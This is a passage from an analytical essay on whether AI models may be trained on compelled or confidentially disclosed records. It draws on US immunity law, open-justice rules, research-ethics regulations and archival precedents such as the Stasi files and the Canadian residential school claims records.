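If a provider trains on protected documents anyway, it isn't clear what a judge could do. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) notes that neither *Morgan* nor *Jeffries* settles what the remedy would be. Judges usually order the other side to return or destroy the documents, but that wouldn't change the model's weights.

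### Immunity and the problem of derived use

American criminal law has a stricter rule for compelled testimony that covers how the information is used afterwards. Under the Fifth Amendment, a witness may refuse to answer questions if her answers could help convict her of a crime. Prosecutors can override her refusal by giving her immunity, and if she still refuses, a judge can jail her for contempt.

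In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court decided how much immunity the government must give a witness when it compels her to incriminate herself. Prosecutors may not use her testimony, or evidence they found by following it up, against her in a criminal case. Lawyers call this use and derivative-use immunity. If a bookkeeper testifies under immunity that she kept a second set of accounts in a storage unit, and prosecutors later charge her, they must prove that all their evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of her testimony, such as a landlord who had already told them about the unit. They may still use her testimony against other people and prosecute her if she lied.

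*Kastigar* doesn't stop anyone from training a model on a witness's compelled testimony, because it protects the witness only in criminal prosecutions. But courts have used it for decades to trace what investigators learned from such testimony, so it is a useful comparison for tracing how the testimony affected a model's weights.

Suppose investigators train a model on thousands of transcripts, including hers, to score businesses for signs of fraud. If the model prints the address of the storage unit and agents go there, the accounts they find are clearly derived from her testimony. If the model gives her new business a high score and agents investigate it, that could count too, since *Kastigar* forbids using compelled testimony as an investigative lead. But it is hard to tell whether her testimony affected the score.

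A literal reading of "derived" covers every output of the model, because the witness's transcript changed the weights a little. Prosecutors could then never use the model against any immunised witness whose testimony was in the training data. A less drastic test is to retrain the model without her transcript and compare the scores. Suppose agents investigate any business that scores above 0.80. If hers scores 0.91 with the transcript and 0.90 without it, they would have investigated her anyway. If it scores 0.81 with the transcript and 0.79 without it, they investigated her because of her testimony.

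This test makes more sense, but it is looser than "wholly independent" suggests. One transcript among thousands rarely changes much, so the test would excuse most uses of most records. It can also be unreliable, because training usually involves some randomness and two models trained on identical data can differ by more than 0.02. Investigators would have to train several models with the transcript and several without it, which is affordable for a small fraud model but not for a large language model.

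*Kastigar* puts the burden of proof on the prosecutors. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, thought this wasn't enough because information can travel a long way through an investigative bureaucracy, so even an honest prosecutor can't be sure that nobody used the testimony. A training pipeline that mixes data from many sources raises the same worry.

The prosecution of Oliver North shows how hard the burden can be to meet. North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors sealed much of their evidence beforehand to show that they already had it. But the hearings were televised nationally, and several trial witnesses had watched them. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside North's convictions and required a line-by-line check of whether his testimony had influenced what the witnesses said. Prosecutors eventually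 dropped the case.

A developer could do something similar by keeping a dated copy of its model and a list of the training data. A model that the developer finished before the bookkeeper testified can't have learned from her testimony. But a model trained on the open web afterwards raises the same problem as North's witnesses, because its training data may include news reports of what she said.

In most other cases, the person complaining has to prove what happened. If the translator accuses the publisher of contempt for training on her drafts, she must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, even though the publisher has the training data. She could try to make the model repeat a passage from her drafts, but failure would prove little, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Lawmakers could adopt *Kastigar*'s burden of proof without its whole ban. A company that got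 documents by court order and then trained a model on similar material would have to show that it had left them out. The company can fairly easily keep a list of its training data, which the translator has no way to make.

### Open justice

These limits all conflict with the principle that courts should work in public so that people can see whether the courts are fair. The Harman undertaking is named after a case about this conflict.

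In 1980 Harriet Harman, a solicitor who later became a member of parliament, represented a prisoner who was suing the Home Office over his confinement in a special unit. The court made the Home Office disclose its documents, and the prisoner's barrister read the material parts of 800 pages aloud in open court. Harman then let a Guardian journalist look through the pages. In *Harman v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1982), the House of Lords upheld a finding of contempt against her by three votes to two. Lord Diplock, in the majority, called compulsory disclosure an "inroad" on people's right to keep their documents to themselves and said it required safeguards against abuse.

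A reporter in the courtroom could therefore print what the barrister read out, but Harman couldn't show the reporter the page. She complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, whose report *Harman v. the United Kingdom* (1986) records a settlement in which the government agreed to seek a change in the law. Under the current English rules, the limit ends once the judge has read the document or someone has referred to it at a public hearing, unless the court orders otherwise. Panopticon's *Use of disclosed documents* (2014) describes a patent case in which the judge permanently barred later use of documents about commercial strategy and secret manufacturing processes. A witness whose statement contains her medical history might persuade a judge to make a similar order, but only if she knows she can ask for one.

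English courts are also making published evidence easier to collect. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *New pilot to provide greater access to Commercial Court case documents* describes a scheme that runs from January 2026 to December 2027 and gives outsiders online access to some documents from public hearings. These include witness statements and their attached expert reports, but not the exhibits attached to witness statements, according to Solicitors Journal's *Open justice by default*. The scheme helps journalists and researchers who once had to apply for each document, and could also help a company collecting text.

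Developers already train AI on court records. Pile of Law, a dataset of about 256 gigabytes that Stanford researchers released in 2022, includes court opinions, documents filed in lawsuits, and decisions on immigration and veterans' benefits. Some of these describe illnesses or family histories that people disclosed to try to win a case. A smaller dataset of Australian judgments on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, includes one man's visa history, with the dates of his stays in the country. He disclosed it as a condition of seeking citizenship, which he had been refused and was appealing for. Investigations can also make private material public, as happened with the Enron emails.

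There is a good case for letting developers train AI on public court records. Anyone may read them, and a model trained on them could help people who can't afford a lawyer, or help researchers check whether judges treat similar defendants alike. A ban would be hard to enforce and could leave the best legal models to companies with private collections of court records, even though the principle of open courts is meant to give everyone access.

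Courts publish testimony so that the public can judge the courts, and training a general chatbot has little to do with that. Collecting public records can also affect people's privacy, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). It let the FBI withhold a person's compiled criminal record, even though the individual entries had been public somewhere, because it saw a large difference between records scattered across courthouses and a summary in one place. A language model isn't exactly a summary of anyone's record, but if it has memorised a witness's testimony, someone can retrieve that testimony without knowing which courthouse to visit.

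North's case is an even clearer example of a claim that outlasts publication. Millions of people had heard his compelled testimony, but prosecutors still couldn't use it to convict him. A witness in a civil case has no such protection once her evidence is public, but the same distinction between keeping testimony secret and limiting its use would make sense for training. She can't reasonably expect legal researchers to ignore what she said in open court, but she has a much better complaint if a developer trains a model on her testimony to produce a risk score about her, or if a chatbot repeats her medical history to a stranger.

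"Pile of Law" suggests that developers could learn from how courts handle sensitive records. Courts seal some files, remove details from others, and let some people appear under initials or a pseudonym. Developers could follow the same practices, and could train on judges' opinions while leaving out witness statements, which contain far more detail than most legal questions need. But courts sometimes seal a record only after someone complains, and by then a developer may have copied it. A judge can have the file taken off the court's website the same day, but that won't remove it from datasets people have already downloaded.

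## Precedents from research ethics

Courts and tax offices can compel people to give information, but researchers usually need consent. Governments adopted that requirement largely in response to experiments on people who couldn't refuse. Yet researchers use cancer registries and disease reports without patients' consent, and few people object. Someone deciding whether to train AI on compelled data could cite either practice as a precedent.

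### Why prisoners get special protection

In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code*, a list of ten principles in its judgment, calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires researchers to let people end an experiment they feel unable to continue. Training on the translator's tax return would fail both requirements, since she had to file it and can't withdraw it from a trained model. But the judges were writing about experiments on people's bodies and did not address the use of their records.

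US rules on human research cover people's records as well as their bodies. Their principles come from *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote for the federal health department in 1979. The commission distinguished coercion, a threat of harm intended to make someone comply, from undue influence, such as offering an excessive reward or threatening to withdraw health services the person is entitled to. By that standard, a public hospital couldn't get valid consent by treating only the patients who agreed to let their records be used to train AI.

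According to *Prisoners as Research Subjects*, by 1975 drug companies had tested new drugs on at least 3,600 American prisoners before anyone else took them. The head of the industry's association testified that there were few alternatives to testing on prisoners. In *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects acknowledged that nearly all the participating prisoners said they had volunteered and wanted the research to continue. It still concluded that prisons didn't allow a high enough degree of voluntariness. The commission argued that if people regularly do things they would avoid in better circumstances, respecting them means protecting them from the pressures that lead them to do so.

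The commission's other reason was fairness. It objected to placing burdens of any size on people because they were captive and easy to reach. This concerned it more than protecting prisoners from the risks of research, which it thought might be rather small. The objection is a good reply to the argument that one record in a million makes no difference to a model, because even a tiny burden can fall unfairly on people who can't refuse it. It has much more force for asylum interviews and prison records than for tax returns, which rich and powerful people also have to file.

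The resulting regulation, published by HHS, covers research that the department conducts or funds. The review board, a committee that checks research on people, must include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative, and most of its other members must have no connection with the prison. Parole boards may not take participation into account. The research must also fit one of four categories:

- the causes and effects of imprisonment and crime;
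- prisons as institutions, or prisoners as imprisoned people;
- conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis;
- practices that are likely to improve the participants' own health or well-being.

HHS's *Prisoner Research* adds a waiver for certain epidemiological studies. A model that predicts which prisoners are at risk of suicide might fit these categories, but a commercial speech recogniser wouldn't. Researchers who use existing records can often skip review, but under the eCFR's *Permitted research involving prisoners*, last amended in 2024, a study that targets prisoners still needs it. A phone company that uses its own money to train a model on prison calls isn't bound by these rules.

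### Samples that researchers used for something else

In 1990, members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in Arizona, began giving blood to university researchers in the hope of learning why so many of them had diabetes. In 2003, they discovered that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*. Some of that work contradicted the tribe's traditional account of its origins.

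The tribe sued. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 to settle. The members also got back their blood and the data from the studies, according to Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case*. No court decided whether the researchers had valid consent. The geneticist responsible said she had permission for wider studies, according to History News Network's *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA*.

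The Havasupai volunteered their blood, and their case shows that people can have a serious complaint about reuse even if nobody compelled them. It supports limits on training with the translator's chat as well as her tax return. Removing names wouldn't have prevented the offence, because the findings about migration concerned the whole tribe. A model trained on de-identified records from one small community could cause the same kind of offence.

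Compulsion is a greater worry in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the authorities were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65, partly through a free health-check programme. The Belgian geneticist Yves Moreau has pressed journals to re-examine papers on the DNA of Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. In February 2024 the journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers from China after finding that consent documents didn't match the research reported.

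Journals usually retract a paper because its findings are unreliable, but these editors acted on doubts about consent, without proof that anyone had forced the donors to take part. A retraction doesn't delete any DNA profiles from a police database, but this approach does leave researchers to show that they got their samples properly, much as the 1976 commission put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to experiment in prisons. A journal could ask the same of an AI developer before publishing its work, and a hospital could do so before buying its model.

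### Disease reports and cancer registries

American doctors must report certain cancers and infections, and patients can't refuse. Compulsory reporting can have large benefits. A 2020 Swedish study used national registers to follow about 1.7 million girls and women, and found that those vaccinated against HPV before age 17 had an 88% lower rate of invasive cervical cancer than those who were unvaccinated. If the registers had included only volunteers, as the Hamburg cancer registry did after it began asking for consent, the result would have been much less reliable.

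The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, doesn't count public health surveillance as research, according to the text in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). *Public Health Data Collection and Implementation of the Revised Common Rule* (2019) notes that no earlier version had specified this. The exclusion covers what a health authority or its contractors need to do to detect and follow disease outbreaks and similar threats. A state health department could therefore train a model on hepatitis reports to spot outbreaks, without consent or a review board's approval. A company that wanted the same reports for a commercial product would have trouble classifying its work as surveillance.

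Surveillance can still go further than patients expect. US laboratories sequence HIV from patients' blood to find out which drugs will work, and health departments receive the sequences. Since 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has required departments to compare the sequences to find groups in which the virus is spreading quickly. This can direct testing and treatment to the people who need them. But patients didn't agree to this use of their data, and some fear prosecution, because many states have laws against exposing others to HIV.

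The Common Rule also exempts a lot of research on existing records. A researcher doesn't need consent if the records are public, or if she writes down nothing that readily identifies anyone and doesn't contact people or try to work out who they are. Another exemption, which fits compelled data closely, covers research done by or for a federal agency with information the government collected for purposes other than research, as long as the project complies with certain federal privacy laws. The Social Security Administration, which holds earnings records for nearly every American worker, includes the same exemptions in its regulations.

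The Common Rule doesn't require stricter review when people were compelled to disclose their data, and this exemption makes reuse easier for the government that compelled the disclosure. The exemption removes only the ethics review, so a researcher at the IRS would still have to obey the tax secrecy law.

### Could a board waive consent for notified diagnoses?

If no exemption applies, a review board may still waive consent. It must find that:

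1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably use information that doesn't identify people;
4. the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare;
5. whenever appropriate, the researchers will give people more information afterwards.

Suppose a federally funded university team wants to use a state's hepatitis C reports, linked to its cancer registry, to train a model that predicts who will develop liver cancer.

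Minimal risk means no more than the risks of daily life or a routine examination. A hepatitis C diagnosis can suggest past drug use, so someone could lose their job if it leaked. A leak is unlikely if the records and the model stay on a secure server, but more likely if the team publishes the weights of a large model that has memorised some records. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by the committee that advises HHS on these rules, predicts that boards would probably consider most such research minimal risk because data collection is now part of everyday life. This standard is odd because it gives people less protection as more organisations collect data about them.

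The second condition is easy to meet because the reports may cover hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom have moved, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. A board might decide the condition isn't met for 200 patients with a rare disease who all attend the same clinic.

The third condition would probably change the project. Matching the hepatitis reports with the cancer registry requires names, but training the model does not. The health department could do the matching and give the team coded records.

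The Common Rule's fourth condition for waiving consent is that the waiver won't adversely affect subjects' rights and welfare. Whether it is met depends partly on what the state promised. If state law reserves hepatitis reports for disease control, using them for something else would arguably violate patients' rights, and the Common Rule leaves such laws in force. The fifth condition is that subjects be given additional pertinent information afterward, where appropriate. A public notice would be safer than a letter, which could reveal a diagnosis to whoever opens it.

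The liver cancer model would therefore have a good chance of approval once the names were removed. A team that wanted the same reports for a general chatbot would struggle to meet the third condition, because a chatbot can learn to discuss hepatitis without any patient's identifiable record.

Two other parts of the rule leave gaps. A board can't waive consent for someone who has refused "broad consent", a general permission for future research on their data. That protects patients who refused when their hospital asked, but not people whose data is held by a health department that never asks. Boards are also told to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. If insurers later used the liver cancer model to charge people with hepatitis C more, that harm wouldn't have counted against the study.

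### The Dachau data

Scientists have argued for decades about whether to use unethically collected data. In 1942 and 1943, Sigmund Rascher and other German doctors immersed nearly 300 prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp in ice water to learn how airmen might survive in cold seas, and at least 80 of the prisoners died.

The main argument for using the results is that they could save lives. The Canadian scientist John Hayward used the Dachau cooling data in his work on survival suits, and no ethical researcher could chill volunteers that far to get better figures. Destroying the data also wouldn't help the victims. But in 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger examined the surviving evidence and found that the experiments were badly designed, the records were incomplete and inconsistent, and some results were probably fabricated. If he was right, the data can't save many lives. His finding leaves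 open what scientists should do with sound data from a crime.

Some opponents say that anyone who uses the data becomes complicit. Defenders reply that nobody can help commit a crime that is already over, and that a scientist can condemn the experiments while citing them. Other opponents worry about incentives. Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist who exposed unethical American experiments in 1966, argued that journals shouldn't publish improperly obtained data even if medicine lost something valuable. He compared this to courts excluding evidence that police obtained unconstitutionally. A publication ban probably wouldn't have stopped Rascher, but it could deter a researcher who needs publications.

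Using data from Nazi experiments also raises the question of respect for the victims. In 1988 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency barred the use of data from Nazi experiments with phosgene, a poison gas, in an agency study of its dangers, after staff scientists objected. Survivors of the camps have disagreed about whether using such data insults the dead or brings some good out of what happened to them.

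The Dachau experiments are a limited precedent for compelled disclosure, because they were crimes and legal compulsion is usually legitimate. A tax office that requires a return under a fair law has done nothing wrong, so a developer who trains on the return isn't complicit in wrongful collection. Any wrong begins with the reuse. The complicity argument applies only when the collection was wrong, as it would be if the police forced people to give DNA, or when an agency broke the law by passing the records on.

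Even if scientists may use data from murders, it doesn't follow that they may use a lawful tax return, though a supporter of reuse might argue that it does. Rascher's cooling curves show how bodies lose heat, and they don't expose anyone's secrets. The translator is alive, the tax office promised her confidentiality, and she has to file again next year.

The argument about incentives applies better to AI training because it doesn't depend on any crime. A ban on commercial training would remove one motive for agencies to ask for more information than they need. The argument about saving lives applies to medical models, but hardly to a general chatbot.

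### Does training count as research?

The Common Rule mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, so a company that trains a model with its own money usually doesn't have to follow it. *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, published by PRIM&R, an association for research ethics professionals, lists commercial control of the data as one of three main reasons much AI research escapes oversight.

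A federally funded team could also argue that it is building a tool rather than doing research, which the Common Rule defines as systematic work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". SACHRP accepts this argument if the team will use the tool only on the original dataset. If the team plans to use it on other people, SACHRP thinks the work resembles developing a diagnostic test and should get the same oversight. Most useful models would fall into this second group, since developers usually train them to work on new cases.

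In practice this wouldn't change much, because most of the work would be exempt or would qualify for a waiver. SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses. One of its examples was conditional disclosure, in which patients who need care have no real choice about whether researchers later use de-identified copies of their records. It also worried about harm to groups, which review boards mostly ignore. The 2026 text of the rule still has the same exemptions.

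The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has gone further with genetic data that it releases only to approved researchers. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on such data, and the model's weights, as derivatives of the data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes. NIH calls these restrictions a temporary pause and explains that such models may memorise and leak the data.

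Much of this genetic data came from people who volunteered for studies. They now have a protection that the Common Rule doesn't give to people whose doctors had to report their diagnoses. A state health department could give those patients the same protection by writing NIH's two restrictions into its agreements with researchers.

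## Precedents from archives

Archives keep census forms, court files and police dossiers long after officials have finished with them. Most of the people in these records never agreed to be in an archive, and many have died, so archivists can't ask for their permission. Instead, archivists close records for a set number of years, open them only for certain purposes, black out details or destroy the files.

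### Closure periods

The US National Archives opens census forms 72 years after the count. The archives and the Census Bureau agreed on that figure in 1952, and Congress wrote it into law in 1978. The census secrecy law protects each form until it is opened, when anyone can read it, including the names.

Researchers used to read old censuses on microfilm. In 2021 the US National Archives put the entire 1940 census online for bulk download, its first release of a full census dataset (Macchi, 2021). The 1950 census followed in 2022. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the archives used its software to extract about 130 million handwritten names from the 1950 forms. A developer can therefore already train a model, without asking permission, on answers that Americans had to give under threat of a penalty.

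The 72-year wait starts at the census, regardless of how old people were when they were counted. If the translator's younger child was three at the 2020 census, the form will open in 2092, when that child is 75 and quite possibly alive. Germany has counted from death instead. An older version of its Federal Archives Act, in the legal database WIPO Lex, barred outsiders from using files about a private individual until 30 years after that person died. A 2017 revision cut the wait to ten years. A rule like this protects people who live long, but archivists have to find out when each person died, which is hardly practical for a whole national census.

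### The Nazi Party cards

A closure period works only if everyone who holds a copy respects it. US forces captured the Nazi Party's membership files at the end of the war. The originals went to Germany's Federal Archives in 1994, while the US National Archives kept microfilm copies. *Provenance Without Context*, by the blogger metaarchivist, reports that German privacy rules still restrict access to the originals. But in early 2026 the US National Archives put its copies of the cards online. Its *Collection of Foreign Records Seized* page offers two card indexes, from 5,442 rolls of microfilm, for bulk download. They contain over 16 million digital objects, according to AWS's *National Archives Catalog* listing.

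The Nazi membership files had been open to visitors for decades, but using them took a lot of time and travel, as the historian Ben Goossen explains in Anabaptist World's *Nazi files' online release furthers historical research opportunities*. *digitizing nazi cards* describes how, after the online release, Dasanaike obtained and transcribed the scans in less than a week to produce a dataset of 3.4 million members. The newspaper Die Zeit used AI to build a public search tool.

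One researcher, in the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *New Approaches to the Nazi Past*, found cards for more than 60 people connected to the arms maker HASAG, which lets historians study ordinary party members there as well as its directors. But metaarchivist warns that a name in Die Zeit's database may come from a duplicate card or a clerical error, and that the tool doesn't appear to include handwritten notes from the cards. A model trained on the extracted names and dates would learn these mistakes, and its users would have no cards to check them against.

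Nazi Party membership cards are closer to volunteered data than to a tax return. The National Archives' *Records Relating to Membership in the Nationalsozialistische Deutsche Arbeiterpartei (NSDAP), 1945–1994* (2026) notes that membership applications carry the applicant's signature, although some people joined under pressure. Few people would put a member's wish for privacy above the public interest in knowing who supported the regime. What a record documents can therefore matter more than how people came to be in it.

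### Access by purpose: the Stasi files

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, gathered much of its information by spying on people without their consent. After reunification, the German parliament passed a law that allows some uses of the files and forbids others, rather than destroying them or opening them to everyone. An English translation is available as *Stasi Records Act* (2017) from the BStU, the agency that then kept the files.

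People may find out whether the Stasi had a file on them and read it. Public bodies may use victims' files to clear someone's name, pay compensation or trace missing people, and prosecutors may use them for serious crimes such as murder. Intelligence services generally may not use victims' files, and had to hand over any they held and keep no copies. If the Stasi learned something by spying on a person, nobody may use it against that person, with exceptions for prosecutions, serious threats to public safety and false statements in certain claims.

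Some permissions also expire. Public employers may check whether senior staff worked for the Stasi, but only with the person's knowledge. The 2017 text would have ended these checks after 2019, but parliament has since extended them to the end of 2030.

The act's definition of "use" includes any processing of the information, so it almost certainly covers training. A model that helped archivists find evidence for compensation claims might fit one of the permitted purposes. A general chatbot would not, because recipients of personal information from the files may use it only for the purpose they received it for or another purpose the act allows. The files now belong to the Federal Archives, and the Bundesarchiv's *Legal basis* confirms that the act still applies to them, together with the general archives law.

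### The Canadian claims records

Canadian courts ordered a large collection of testimony destroyed unless the people who gave it choose to keep it. Between the 1860s and the 1990s, Canada made over 150,000 Indigenous children (First Nations, Inuit and Métis) attend residential schools, which religious organisations ran and the federal government funded. The system was meant to cut children off from their families and cultures, and thousands suffered physical, emotional and sexual abuse.

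Under a 2006 settlement, former pupils of Canada's Indian residential schools could receive a payment based on how long they had spent there. Survivors of serious abuse could also claim compensation through the Independent Assessment Process, in which an adjudicator heard each person in private. To get this compensation, they had to describe the abuse and how it had affected their lives. No law required anyone to make a claim, so the disclosure was conditional rather than compelled.

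Officials promised claimants confidentiality. Kathleen Keating, an adjudicator who presided over more than 500 hearings, recalled that some people were physically sick at the thought of their families or communities finding out what they had said.

During the hearings, the chief adjudicator and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was documenting the history of the schools, asked an Ontario judge what should happen to the records. The federal government argued that they were government records and that the judge had no power to order their destruction. The judge ordered the records destroyed after 15 years, during which claimants could choose to preserve their own files. An appeal court largely agreed and, according to Law Times, described the issue as whether survivors control their stories "or whether others do".

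The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in *Canada (A.G.) v. Fontaine* (2017). It accepted that both claimants and alleged abusers had relied on confidentiality, and that the process couldn't have worked without it. A guide for applicants had mentioned federal privacy and archiving laws, but the court gave this no weight, partly because the guide wasn't part of the settlement. The judges recognised that some claimants who had died without getting a choice might have wanted their files kept, but considered destroying those files a "lesser injustice" than disclosing what most claimants had expected to stay private.

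The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation's *IAP/ADR Records* page explains that survivors can get a copy of their file, give it to the centre's archive, or do both until the retention period ends on 19 September 2027. If they do nothing, the file will be destroyed. Those who give their file to the centre choose between open access and restricted access, which lets researchers see personal details only under strict confidentiality conditions. Information that identifies anyone else is removed first. Survivors can later withdraw their file, but the centre can't recall details that have already become public.

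If a survivor does nothing, nobody can use the testimony, whereas an opt-out like the one in the European Health Data Space would allow its use.

The centre also holds over 7,000 statements that it and the commission gathered for the historical record. In its *Statement on Survivor Testimony and Independent Assessment Process (IAP) Records*, the centre promises never to destroy testimony in its care. A survivor could have described the same abuse to the commission and to an adjudicator, much as the translator gave the same figures to a chatbot and the tax office. Canada keeps the account given to the commission but by default destroys the one given to the adjudicator. This is a good precedent for stricter rules on conditional disclosure, but the court relied heavily on the promise of confidentiality. If officials had told claimants from the start that historians would read their files, the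 case for destruction would have been much weaker.

### For and against destroying the testimony

Two witnesses disagreed about the order at a hearing in March 2026 (Standing Senate Committee on Indigenous Peoples, *Evidence*, 2026). Michael DeGagné, co-chair of the National Council for Reconciliation, argued that many people would never have spoken without the promise of confidentiality. He thought historians should therefore accept losing testimony they would not otherwise have had, and he noted that plenty of other testimony about the schools survives. But he regretted that nobody had asked claimants whether others could see their accounts 20 years later, with their families' agreement.

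Raymond Frogner, the centre's head of archives, replied that keeping a record doesn't mean publishing it. Archives have kept medical, legal and financial files sealed for generations. He noted that no Canadian archivist had testified about this practice in the original case. He estimated that 35,000 people went through the claims process, about a fifth of the children sent to the schools. Destroying the claimants' testimony would remove some of the best evidence against people who deny the abuse.

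Frogner's proposal would satisfy both sides if a locked archive were sure to stay locked, but claimants would have to trust every future government and archivist. A legislature can also lift secrecy, as the US Congress did with the census in 1942. Locked files might therefore end up in a training dataset. Destroying them would prevent this, but destruction can't be undone, and it takes the choice away from anyone who doesn't hear about the deadline in time.

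Frogner told the senators that the centre had written to more than 600 band councils (First Nations' local governments) and was using community radio and social media. He said survivors were coming forward, "albeit slowly", and he wanted the federal government to do more. A petition to preserve the records closed that month with more than 13,000 signatures. As of December 2026, survivors have just over nine months left to decide.

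### The University of Virginia protocol

Frogner's centre also wants to use AI to transcribe millions of handwritten pages, some of them in 19th-century missionary French. That could help families find out what happened to children who never came home. Archivists are more worried about training models on the records, which transcription doesn't require.

In January 2026 the University of Virginia Library published *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026), a set of rules that other archives can adopt. Under these rules, an archive would refuse access for irreversible training unless the developer can show which items the model's outputs came from and the archive has an enforceable right to stop further use. This rules out training general-purpose commercial models by default, but allows look-up tools that cite their sources and narrow models that the archive can shut down.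 Lo accepts that an archive probably won't win the right to have a large model destroyed if it was trained on many collections, and would have to settle for keeping its records out of later training.

The protocol gives more control to whoever handed over the records than to the people they describe. If a tax office transferred old returns to an archive, the strictest sample clause would require the tax office's written consent before any training, but not the taxpayers'. The blogger metaarchivist makes a similar criticism using the Nazi Party cards, where the people named on the cards and their descendants have the most at stake. An archive could still refuse to allow training under the protocol's general ban on uses that breach privacy expectations or endanger vulnerable people.

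The protocol also can't control records that are already open. It doesn't directly govern public-domain material that has no donor, community or ethical restrictions, so it probably doesn't cover the 1940 census. Anyone can download the Nazi Party cards, so a developer doesn't need to negotiate with the archive.

### Is training a kind of access?

Archivists usually let people read a document unless there is a specific reason not to. They are more cautious about permanent acts, such as giving away part of a collection. In *Memory Without Origin*, Lo (2026) argues that training a model on records belongs with these permanent acts. No later archivist can remove the records from the model, and its users can't reliably tell which records an answer came from.

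But a historian also remembers what she reads, and an archive can't make her forget it. If she writes a book, the archive can't recall every copy. After years of reading, she may know things about a period that she can no longer trace to a particular page. Why, then, should an archive that admits historians turn away developers?

Irreversibility isn't unique to training. An archive loses control when it releases a copy, whether that copy is a book, a dataset or a file of model weights. The National Archives can't recall the Nazi Party cards that people have downloaded, even if nobody ever trains a model on them, but an archive can delete a small model that has never left its own computers.

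A historian can sign a confidentiality agreement, face consequences if she breaks it, and decide that her readers don't need to know about someone's illness. A model's developer could sign the same agreement and filter the records, but would find it hard to guarantee which details the model will repeat. Unlike any historian, a model can also learn from every file in a collection and then answer questions from millions of people.

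Releasing a model is therefore more like publishing than reading. An archivist who wouldn't let a researcher publish a file should be reluctant to let a developer release a model trained on it, unless good tests show that nobody can extract the file's contents. Archives already make a similar exception for statistics, often letting historians publish totals from files they couldn't quote.

Lo's requirement that models identify their sources helps researchers check whether an answer is true. But if a model had to cite the transcript behind each answer about residential schools, the citation could help someone identify the survivor who testified. For confidential testimony, an archive may have to choose between letting readers check a claim and protecting the person who made it.

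### Datasets built on continuing consent

Sometimes developers can avoid old records by asking people for new data. AiLECS, a research centre run by Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, works on software that detects images of child sexual abuse. Training the software on images that police have seized, the obvious source, risks ignoring the wishes of the victims they show. The lab plans to detect children and sexual content separately, so that it can train on ordinary childhood photographs and on pornography made by consenting adults.

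The lab's My Pictures Matter campaign asks adults to donate photographs of themselves as children. The people pictured therefore decide whether their photographs are used, unlike the children in MegaFace, whose parents had posted their pictures. The lab wants consent to be free, informed, specific to a purpose and given before any use, and it wants people to be able to withdraw it. To respect withdrawals fully, a developer would have to record which photographs went into each model and retrain or retire the affected models when people withdraw.

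A tax office could similarly invite people to donate their returns for training. But volunteers may differ from people who don't volunteer, and it's too late to ask people who have died. Consent-based datasets also can't replace every sensitive record. For example, police will probably still need to test the AiLECS software on real abuse images before relying on it.

### Can the passing of time replace consent?

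Waiting to release records weakens some of the reasons for needing consent, though it doesn't replace permission. Most adults in a 72-year-old census have died, and a living person is unlikely to lose her job because of what her father earned in 1950. A fixed closure period also spares archivists from tracing millions of people and keeps the records complete.

How much the passage of time weakens the case for confidentiality depends on the record. An old address soon becomes harmless, but testimony about abuse may not. Frogner meets survivors who don't want even their relatives to see their files, so opening the files after the survivors die could give access to the people they most wanted to exclude. A dead person's record can also reveal an inherited disease that affects living relatives. A promise of confidentiality with no end date doesn't obviously lapse when the person dies.

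A closure period is fairer if people can learn about it before they answer. Americans filling in a census form today can find out that their answers will become public in 72 years, but people who answered in 1940 couldn't, because officials didn't agree on that figure until 1952. Congress also didn't have bulk downloads or AI training in mind when it adopted the rule in 1978.

The passage of time can also be a reason to stop using records for a particular purpose. This may be why the German parliament put a time limit on checking public employees against the Stasi files, though it later extended the limit. The longer ago someone worked for the Stasi, the less relevant it is to whether they can be trusted with a job now.

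An archive could reasonably justify releasing century-old tax returns for AI training by their age if the returns listed only wages and addresses and everyone named in them had died. It would need a better reason to release the doctors' letters that some taxpayers had attached.

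## Models trained on health records and population registers

Unlike most archives, health services and statistics offices keep adding to their records about living people, and researchers have trained models on such records for nearly whole countries. In Denmark, researchers trained a model called life2vec on income and hospital data and published their results. In England, the health service paused a similar model, Foresight, about a month after its launch because doctors' organisations objected.

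### life2vec: lives as sequences of events

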